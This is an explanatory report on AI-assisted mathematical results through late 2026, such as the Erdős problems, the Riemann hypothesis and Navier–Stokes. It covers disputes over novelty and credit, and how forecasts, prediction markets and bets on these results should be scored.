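P versus NP was also open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A computer can quickly check a completed Sudoku even on an enormous grid, but with every known method, the time needed to fill one in can grow extremely fast as the grid gets larger. Aaronson, who works on this kind of question, calls P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis is settled.

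One of Astra's August results is that any formula for the permanent needs on the order of n⁴/log n operations. This is still far from settling an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which would require proving that the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

In August Litt noted that AI's strong results covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. Brown similarly said that Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Since then AI has settled harder problems in more fields, and in the Riemann proof it supplied part of the method as well as the calculations. But people had posed all the problems it solved, so the autumn results are not evidence that AI can decide which questions are worth asking.

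## Disputes over what counts as a new AI result

People can agree that a proof is correct but disagree about whether it is new, whether it matters, how much of it the AI did and who deserves the credit. Scoring many forecasts about open problems requires taking a side in these disputes, because a prediction that AI will "solve" a problem rarely covers them.

### Whether the result was new

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts. Sawhney and OpenAI's Mark Sellke went on to search the literature with GPT-5. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made "significant partial progress" on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for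 science, put it more strongly:

> "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems"

Weil added that the problems had all been open for decades, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim. In *Erdosgate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that about 100,000 people saw a similar post by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. Marcus points out that the phrase "found a solution" misled them into thinking GPT-5 had worked out the solutions, when it had located papers that already contained them.

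Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot, Bloom said that "open" on his site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "this is embarrassing", and Meta's Yann LeCun wrote that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted the post. Bubeck conceded that the solutions had come from the literature, but said that searching it is hard and that GPT-5's help was valuable.

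Some critics then understated the value of the result. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". But Bloom had spent more than two years cataloguing these problems and didn't know of the papers the model found, so finding them was useful to mathematicians, even though it wasn't new mathematics.

Suppose someone had forecast in early October 2025 that AI would solve an open Erdős problem by the end of the year. The forecast came true within weeks if the rule counted any problem that Bloom's site moved from open to solved because of AI, but it may have missed the deadline by four days if the rule required a new proof. Kevin Barreto believed that the Christmas solution to problem 333 was the first new solution a language model had found by itself, but it proved to be a rediscovery. His and Liam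 Price's new solution to problem 728 came on 4 January 2026.

A question that closed at noon on Christmas Day could have resolved Yes and been proved wrong by the evening. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto told the site's users he had now fallen for this twice and asked them to search the literature more carefully. Lean can't detect the problem, because a proof copied from an old paper is just as valid as a new one. A claim of novelty therefore always remains provisional, since no search can rule out an older paper with the same result.

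Terence Tao later set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It distinguishes full solutions from partial results, and new solutions from rediscoveries. These distinctions can greatly change a total. In January 2026, for example, the team led by Google DeepMind searched 700 problems and found AI solutions to 13 that were supposedly open, but only four of the solutions were new. The success rate was 0.6%, or 1.9% if rediscoveries count. The true rate might be somewhat higher, because the team didn't have enough experts to read every answer. It used AI to discard the ones that looked wrong, and some of those may have been right.

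Partial results cause a different problem, since Erdős didn't always state his questions clearly. Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each one. An AI can solve a question as Erdős wrote it but miss the harder one he probably meant, and two honest scorers could then disagree about whether the solution is full or partial.

Epoch AI (2026) lists every known solution to the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, whether or not AI was involved. It also gives the model, the date and, where available, the transcript for each of its own attempts. A transcript makes rediscoveries easier to detect, because it shows what the model read and which results it relied on.

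### Whether the result was significant

Two months before the Erdős episode, on 20 August 2025, Bubeck wrote on X that "gpt-5-pro can prove new interesting mathematics". His evidence was a proof about gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method starts at some point x and repeatedly steps downhill, moving further where the slope is steeper:

new x = x − η × (slope at x).

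The step size, η, controls how far the method moves. Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir had asked in a March 2025 paper, *Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?*, whether each step always improves the function by no more than the previous one did. If so, a graph of the function's value after each step is convex, meaning that it flattens out as it falls. The answer matters because people often stop when progress slows, which might be too soon if the next step could bring a bigger improvement.

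Barzilai and Shamir studied bowl-shaped functions whose slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. They proved that improvements never grow if η is at most 1, and showed that improvements can grow if η is between 1.75 and 2.

Such a failure is easy to construct, for example with the function that equals x²/2 for x ≤ 1 and x − ½ for x > 1, starting at x = −2.25 with η = 1.8.

| Step | x | Slope at x | Value of the function | Improvement |
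|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.25 | −2.25 | 2.53 | – |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |

The second step improves the value by more than the first, so the graph isn't convex. The first version of the paper left open what happens when η is between 1 and 1.75. Bubeck gave the problem to GPT-5 Pro, which proved that improvements never grow for any η up to 1.5. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct.

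But people had already done better. In April, a second version of the paper, with Moslem Zamani as an additional author, had extended the guarantee to 1.75, which settled the question. Bubeck said so in the same series of posts and gave it as the reason for not publishing the AI's proof.

The AI's proof differed from the one in the second version and gave a weaker result, so it probably hadn't copied that version. Ernest Ryu, who works in this field, was impressed that the model needed so little human input. He also thought an experienced PhD student could have found the proof in a few hours.

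GPT-5 Pro closed two-thirds of the gap that the first version had left, but it didn't improve on what was known in August. The same proof would have been new in March. The result would fulfill a forecast that AI will "improve a published bound", because the first version was a published bound, but not a forecast that AI will "improve the best known bound". The second wording is better, but somebody still has to check what the best known bound was at the time of the result.

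The result would have been small even in March. Barzilai and Shamir had only just posed the question, so it was far short of the ten-year minimum Epoch AI now sets for its open problems.

### Whether the AI worked alone

Nearly everything known about who did what in the Riemann proof comes from a short note by Levent Alpöge, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Alpöge says he supplied the starting ideas and the direction, and Claude then took the lead. He describes Claude's proposal for how many theta lifts to chain together as one of "tens" of such contributions. He and Claude wrote the formal proof together.

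Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits if Claude looks capable. But he also has a personal reason to emphasise his own part, since any prize would go to him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, says the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI results. His timeline of the proof starts with an OpenAI result, so a rival company's AI contributed too.

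An earlier Anthropic result is closer to autonomous. In August 2026 an employee, Jarred Sumner, asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic describes as an "unintended byproduct". The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it alone with the argument. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, took responsibility only for communicating the result. But according to the paper, Sumner "guided the investigation", and a strict scorer would want to know whether that guidance included any mathematics.

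A forecast that "AI will help prove the Riemann hypothesis" came true in November 2026, but a forecast that "AI will prove it without human ideas" has not. The second forecast is now harder to test by giving a new model only the statement of the hypothesis, because future models will probably have seen the proof during training.

### Who deserves the credit

The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations began with a rumour that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize problem. By 22 August 2026, they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They wanted time to turn it into a readable paper, but the rumour spread. OpenAI admits that the rumour inspired its own attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Buckmaster announced the Euler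 result just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI learned from the pair's work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He also says OpenAI first told him the model had been given only the problem statement, but he learned during the same call that a whole team had been working on the problem and had started the model on easier versions. The method also made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to produce blowup with a smooth outside force. But he wrote that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

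OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work. According to Live Science, the company says that Buckmaster's prompts to Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. OpenAI gives Buckmaster and Alpöge priority for the Euler result and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's training data, so they can't settle this part of the dispute. But the rumour was useful to OpenAI even if no drafts leaked. Bubeck estimates that the computing cost several million dollars, and a company is much more willing to spend that on a problem if it has heard that two mathematicians using AI are close to a solution. A forecaster who treats the result as a sign of what AI can do with any famous problem should allow for that advantage.

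Both teams also relied on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who hadn't used AI. By 2023 the two had shown that a version of the Euler equations can blow up under an irregular outside force. The missing step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Tao (2026) likewise described Buckmaster and Alpöge's work as an extension of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach.

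Mathematicians normally get credit for theorems that build on published work, and it would be odd to hold AI to a stricter standard. A forecast that AI would solve a Millennium problem therefore came true on 8 September, whichever side is right about the drafts. A forecast that AI would do it "autonomously" is much less certain to have come true. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names only OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together.

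The complaint about OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was narrower. The committee of outside experts accepted the mathematics, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Two weeks before that proof came out, the mathematician Sophie Huiberts had made a similar complaint in *This is normal bad work* (2026) about the 719 PDFs that OpenAI released in early October. She argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known.

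Poor attribution is unfair to the people whose work it leaves out and makes forecasts harder to score. If a paper doesn't separate old ideas from new ones, a reader can't tell whether the AI had a major insight or completed the last step of somebody else's program. The Yang–Mills proof would count under a rule that requires experts to accept the proof, but not under one that requires a paper fit to publish without changes.

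The names on AI papers are a poor guide to who did the work, because each company has its own policy on authorship. OpenAI has listed only itself as author since August, and a spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one such paper was "the result of work from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. A forecast that "an AI will be the sole author of an important theorem" could come true at Anthropic and fail at Google DeepMind even if their AIs produced the results in the same way.

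Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which says that credit and responsibility belong to people and should not be given to automated systems. Timothy Gowers disagrees in at least one case. He notes that OpenAI's model used substantial human mathematics to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but he thinks no person should get credit for the solution itself. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has traditionally combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed by mistakes. An AI can do the first two but not the last, so Gowers and the declaration's signatories may partly have different roles in mind.

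### Whether an unreadable proof is a solution

The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann proof. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," said its president, Martin Bridson, quoted by Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can then appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, before it decides whether to award the prize.

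Alpöge released Lean code and a four-page note, so the two-year waiting period hasn't started. If a journal published the proof on 1 January 2027, the institute could not award the prize before January 2029 under the current rules. The institute can relax the conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. It can also change the rules.

The institute may give the prize to one person or divide it among several, but its rules don't provide for awarding it to an AI. If a solution depends crucially on earlier insights, the institute can include the people who had them in the award, which for Navier–Stokes could mean Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim that prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

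The Clay Mathematics Institute set out its general position on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the announcement of a formally verified Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but also described an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It acknowledged that formal verification was far less developed when it wrote the prize rules. It still considers the rules' principles valid, because they concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

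That last phrase assumes that mathematicians accept a proof because they understand it, but they have mostly accepted the Riemann proof without yet understanding it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it and congratulated Alpöge. Yet the explanation in his note made so little sense to specialists that one of them told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The rules list "general acceptance" as a condition and don't mention understanding, so the institute could award the prize for a proof that mathematicians accept but can't explain, though its December statement suggests that it would be reluctant to.

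There is a good argument for counting the bare verdict as a solution. For more than a century, mathematicians have proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X". Every such X is now a theorem that others can use immediately in their own work, even if nobody reads the 17 million lines.

The opposing argument is that mathematicians wanted the proof mainly for the ideas they expected it to contain. Tao (2026) made this case about Navier–Stokes on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well the equations work, so a yes-or-no answer would change little for them. The problem was valuable because work on it could lead to further progress. Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil it for that purpose, since people work less on a solved problem even if nobody has learned much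 from the solution.

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) lists the three results of 20 November in order of how "digested" they are, with the Riemann proof last. This ordering is more useful than a yes or no because a result can become more digested over time. If people rewrite the Riemann proof as a paper that number theorists can follow, forecasts of a readable proof will come true later than forecasts of a valid one.

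OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof raised another question about what counts as a solution. The proof uses a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, so Scientific American judged that it solves the problem as written. But many experts had pictured the problem without a force, and some might say that OpenAI used a loophole. A forecaster who relied on a popular summary instead of the official description might not have known that such a proof would count. The distinction may matter less for forecasts that run beyond November 2026, because Alpöge and Buckmaster released a computer-checkable proof of blowup without a force that month, although their written version was still incomplete.

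### Two rules for the same proof

The prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* describes the milestone in its background text as "a single AI system producing a formally accepted proof". "Formally accepted" could mean that a proof checker accepts the proof or that a body such as the Clay Institute officially recognises it. Traders at one point gave the event a 31% chance.

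Suppose two forecasters had predicted whether AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. One gave 31%, borrowing the market's number, and the other gave 5%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, depend on which meaning the question uses:

| Resolution criterion | Outcome | Score for 31% | Score for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof checker accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that someone found with AI | Yes, in November 2026 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
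| The Clay Institute awards its prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that someone found with AI | No, unless the institute changes its rules before the deadline | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

The forecaster who said 31% looks better under the first criterion, and the one who said 5% looks better under the second. Both criteria apply to the same 17 million lines of Lean, but the second can't resolve Yes by the deadline because of a waiting period unrelated to AI's abilities. With the market's deadline of the end of 2029, the second criterion could still resolve Yes under the current rules, but only if a journal published the proof by the end of 2027.

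## Surveys and prediction markets on famous open problems

About a year before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, asked 277 experts whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027. That was much too low judged by the mathematics, but it may still turn out to be a good forecast under FRI's rules, which leave the verdict to the Clay Mathematics Institute.

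### The LEAP panel

FRI asked the question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 policy researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Mathematicians weren't a separate group, though at least one took part.

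Respondents gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the six remaining problems by each of three dates.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Past rate of solving conjectures | 9% | 20% | 47% |

The superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts', but the experts disagreed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

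The last row of the table is a calculation based on AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. AI Impacts, a research group, collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years. A conjecture's chance of falling in a given year was about 0.7%, however long it had already been open. If the six Millennium problems behave like this and are independent, the chance that all of them stay open for t years is

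2^(−6t/100).

The period from September 2025 to the end of 2030 is about 5.3 years, which gives a 20% chance that at least one of the six problems will be solved by then.

The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as these figures, even though the past rate predates modern AI. The match is probably a coincidence. AI Impacts warns that its data may be biased, and the Clay Institute chose its problems for their difficulty, so they may stay open longer than ordinary conjectures. If their half-life were 200 years, the figure for 2030 would be 10%, which would mean the median expert expected AI to double the rate. Either way, the experts expected AI to make only a modest difference before 2030.

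### Why the experts disagreed

Many of the forecasters who gave low estimates pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought the rest needed new concepts, or that AI would need a new architecture to solve them. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only ones that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians".

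That was a fair description of AI in the autumn of 2025. The mistake was to assume that famous problems can't be solved with known techniques. The quasi-Riemann proof of October 2026 solved one that way.

Forecasters with high estimates often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified in press reports as Navier–Stokes. Most forecasters in this group also expected better versions of existing language models to be enough, especially with Lean and human collaborators. Levent Alpöge and Claude used a similar approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

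Answers to LEAP's other questions suggest that the panel tended to underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. AI passed 75% on the corrected benchmark in June 2026.

In another round of the survey, which ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time FRI published the forecasts, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% was only five of the 15 problems.

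### How the question could still resolve No

Under Murphy and colleagues' rules, the question resolves Yes if there are credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. The help counts as substantial if a majority of five mathematicians from the relevant field agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

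These rules don't require the institute to award its prize, but many forecasters who gave low probabilities assumed that they did. Since the institute waits at least two years after publication, this assumption made a Yes by 2027 nearly impossible. Mayland, also a co-author of the LEAP paper, reasoned this way in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He gave only 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. For 2030 he gave twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's remark.

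The institute hasn't yet decided about the Riemann proof. If it confirms a solution before the end of 2027 without awarding a prize, Mayland's forecast for that date gets a Brier score of 0.96 and the median expert's gets 0.81, where 0 is perfect. If it doesn't, Mayland's gets 0.0004 and the median expert's gets 0.01. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on how quickly the institute decides. Mayland warned that with a badly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

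### The Riemann hypothesis on Metaculus

Metaculus asked its users, "When will the Riemann Hypothesis be resolved?" In July 2025 the median answer from 65 forecasters was April 2044, according to a list of related questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). They put the chance of a resolution before 19 June 2030 at 25%.

A year later the median was still in the 2040s, as Mowshowitz reports, even though AI had by then disproved the unit distance conjecture. By mid-November 2026 the median had moved to 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) also reports that the estimate was 2035 only days before Alpöge's announcement. The final forecast was therefore about nine years too late.

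Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to treat 2035 as what forecasters believed in November, because many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. Suppose nine people forecast 2030, 2034, 2038, 2041, 2044, 2050, 2058, 2065 and 2075. The median is 2044. AI then makes a big advance, and the people who had said 2041, 2050 and 2058 come back and change their answers to 2028. The other six have stopped following the question. In order, the answers are now

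2028, 2028, 2028, 2030, 2034, 2038, 2044, 2065, 2075.

The new median is 2034, although everyone who has reconsidered since the advance predicts 2028. Metaculus reduces the median's lag by giving newer forecasts more weight, but doesn't eliminate it. Mowshowitz concludes that the up-to-date expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

Recent forecasts also underestimated how soon a proof would come. Aaronson recalls that at a dinner the night before the announcement, someone suggested that an AI proof was several years away. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, posted an exchange in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Reviewing its errors, Claude identified the biggest as failing to treat the question itself as evidence. People are more likely to ask whether a proof will appear in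 the next 40 days if they have heard that one exists.

Metaculus also had a second, smaller forecast of the same event. In November 2025, 21 people who were forecasting dates for all six Millennium problems gave median dates of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis, May 2052 for Yang–Mills and September 2072 for P versus NP. The two Riemann medians differ by more than 15 years, which is a reason not to treat either as the settled view of forecasters. With so few people, the median depends heavily on who answers.

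### Betting on any Millennium problem

Forecasters who considered the Millennium problems as a group expected faster progress, but they disagreed just as much. In January 2025, 182 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* put the chance at 58%. But in November 2025, 61 people answering another Metaculus question gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution, and less than a 25% chance of one before October 2028.

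Time explains only part of this difference. If the chance of a solution was the same each month, ten months without one would have lowered the 58% to about 46%. The rest presumably comes from different people or different rules. The more optimistic forecast turned out to be better, although it was older. Its question had already closed to new forecasts by January 2025, so its forecasters couldn't lower their estimates during a quiet year.

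Several other questions were specifically about AI:

| Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 38% |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | July 2025 | 31% |
| AI does so independently, in a peer-reviewed journal, before 2030 | August 2025 | 27% |

The 38% comes from *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a Metaculus question with 230 forecasters. It covers whether AI will solve the next problem, regardless of when, so a forecaster could expect AI to take a very long time and still give a high probability. The 31% is from *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, and the 27% is from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 18 forecasters.

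Independence and peer review are demanding conditions, but the forecast that included them was only about four points lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different. Still, forecasters in 2025 don't seem to have thought much about a result like the Riemann proof, which meets neither condition.

In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave an average date of March 2034. Traders put 19% on the years from 2040 to 2050, which helped pull the average later. The median implied by their odds was around the end of 2032, still six years after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

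### When a low forecast was right

Some very low odds turned out to be justified. In October 2025, Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* gave a 2% chance that someone would solve Navier–Stokes with AI's help by the end of that year, and nobody did. The forecast can't show whether a proof nine months later would have surprised the traders.

In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* put the chance at 3%. They were right too, but only because the proof came from Anthropic. A trader who bet against OpenAI because they thought AI was nowhere near a proof would have made the same profit as one who expected Anthropic to find it first.

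In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance to no proof, 20% to people and AI working together, 3% to AI alone and 1.7% to people alone. They were right that collaboration was the most likely route to a proof. But the market had only 16 traders. Its rules also require publication in a prestigious journal, so it could still resolve to "no proof".

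The clearest failure is the forecast on Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*, which covers the conjectures listed as open on a Wikipedia page as of August 2025. In December 2025 traders gave a 13% chance that AI would solve at least one before 2027. Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 appears to count as a solution, though the market's creator still has to judge whether most mathematicians accept it as AI's work.

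The odds in this market were inconsistent. Traders gave a 65% chance to a solution before 2032 but only 63% to one before 2033, although any solution before 2032 would also be one before 2033. Anyone could have made a profit in Manifold's play money by correcting the mistake, but none of the roughly 19 traders had done so, so the 13% may not have been carefully considered either.

### Ajeya Cotra's two mathematics forecasts

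In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts on Planned Obsolescence about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In mathematics and each of four other areas, she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. The easier mathematics task was to solve the hardest problem in the 2026 IMO. In 2025 AI systems had all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. The harder task was to write, "from scratch", a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

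The IMO took place in Shanghai in July, and several AI systems got full marks. The prediction about the paper was harder to score. In an August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra wrote about deciding that AI had met it too, after agents settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers accepted. But when Cotra announced this on X, several people replied that AI couldn't explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself.

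Cotra then called the result ambiguous. The forecast had been mostly about the mathematics, so it felt "beaten in spirit", but AI's writing was still so poor that a strict scorer might not count the task as done even by the end of the year. The low marks for writing in October's First Proof test partly supported this doubt. But the factoring paper that Google's Cogentic wrote in November from only an initial prompt contains the sort of theorem a top venue might publish. Cotra's wording requires only a paper that *could* get published, so a scorer can guess what a journal would decide without waiting for its decision.

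### What one outcome says about calibration

Two of these forecasts have fairly clear outcomes:

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: AI solves the hardest 2026 IMO problem | 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Manifold: AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 | 13% | (0.13 − 1)² = 0.76 |

Cotra's forecast was much more accurate, but neither score is enough to tell whether the forecaster was well calibrated. That would take many forecasts from the same people.

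Cotra's ten forecasts are a small step in that direction. If they are well calibrated, about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones should happen by the end of the year. By mid-August, with more than four months left, Cotra counted two of the easier tasks as definitely done and a third as probably done. Of the harder tasks, only the mathematics paper had arguably happened. These results are roughly consistent with good calibration, even though Cotra thought that mathematics was far ahead of the forecasts and that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster overall. Forecasts can be well calibrated across several subjects and still underestimate progress in one of them.

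A single outcome is stronger evidence about extreme forecasts than about moderate ones. If one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens, the outcome favours the second person by only two to one. A slightly better record elsewhere would easily outweigh that. But the Riemann proof favours a forecast of 5% over Claude's 0.05% by a hundred to one. Events that truly have a 0.05% chance happen once in 2,000 times, so Claude is much more likely to have been overconfident than unlucky. This conclusion still needs some caution, because Wildeford would have had little reason to post Claude's forecast if no proof had appeared.

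When a problem is solved earlier than forecast, the forecasters may have underestimated AI or overestimated the problem's difficulty. Häggström mentions the second explanation but considers it mostly an excuse. For a single problem it is hard to tell which is right, since either error would make a forecast of 2035 too late. It is easier across many problems, because the famous ones AI helped to settle in 2026 are unlikely to have all been easy all along.

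### P versus NP after 20 November

After the Riemann proof, some traders went from underestimating AI to possibly overestimating it. On Kalshi, where people bet real money on events, the odds that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Patrick McKenzie, who pointed out the jump.

Mowshowitz called it an overreaction, though he thought the earlier 5% had been too low. He objected most clearly to the 16% chance traders gave of a solution appearing and passing verification by the end of 2026, which was only 37 days away. He had no strong opinion on the new odds for 2028, and thought those for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

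Bayes' rule gives a way to check the size of the jump. It multiplies the old probability by the ratio

(chance of the news if the event is coming) ÷ (overall chance of the news).

This ratio has to be 10 for the chance to rise from 5% to 50%. That requires the overall chance of a Riemann proof by November 2026 to have been at most 10% beforehand, even if such a proof was certain in every case where P versus NP is settled before 2028. Forecasters did think a proof that soon was unlikely, so a jump this large is possible. But there is no good reason to assume the proof was certain in those cases, since AI might have settled P versus NP in 2027 without proving the Riemann hypothesis first, or might have proved both that year. If the chance of a Riemann proof by November 2026 was 30% in those cases and 5% overall, the ratio is 6, and the chance of P versus NP being settled before 2028 should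 have risen to only 30%.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced their Navier–Stokes proof on the same day as the Riemann news. Mowshowitz believed the original 5% was already out of date. If he was right, part of the jump was also a late response to the results of September and October.

The 16% is harder to defend. If traders gave 16% to the rest of 2026 and 50% to the whole period before 2028, they implied about a 5% chance for an average 37-day stretch of 2027. They thought a proof was three times as likely in the last five weeks of 2026, even though AI would presumably be stronger in 2027. That makes sense only if they suspected that someone already had a proof and hadn't announced it. Claude had overlooked this possibility, which wasn't absurd after the Riemann announcement. But on 5 December P versus NP was still open, with 26 days left for a proof to appear and pass verification.

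## Mathematicians' predictions and bets

On 9 March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, posted a thread on X making fun of grand claims about AI. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI joined the discussion and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 that by 2030 AI could write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Litt conceded in August 2026.

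### The terms

Litt agreed to pay $750 if he lost. If he thought AI had a chance p of succeeding, his expected gain in dollars was

250(1 − p) − 750p = 250 − 1,000p,

which is positive only if p is below 25%. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) describes the bet as a 25% forecast. Strictly, the odds show only that Litt thought the chance was at most 25% and Besiroglu thought it was at least 25%, but Litt later gave 25% as his own estimate in an interview with Epoch AI.

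The conditions appear on a Manifold market Besiroglu opened on the same question, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025). By March 2030, the best models had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals*. They had to do the research themselves, without detailed mathematical guidance, for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt explained that this limit was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. Litt was the judge, and he intended to give Besiroglu the win if the outcome was unclear.

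The bet required AI to be able to produce *Annals*-level papers repeatedly, so one lucky counterexample to a major conjecture wouldn't count, but both men accepted that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would. The bet was mainly about whether AI could do this work on its own. When they settled the terms, Litt thought AI would quite likely be involved in an *Annals*-level paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one autonomously.

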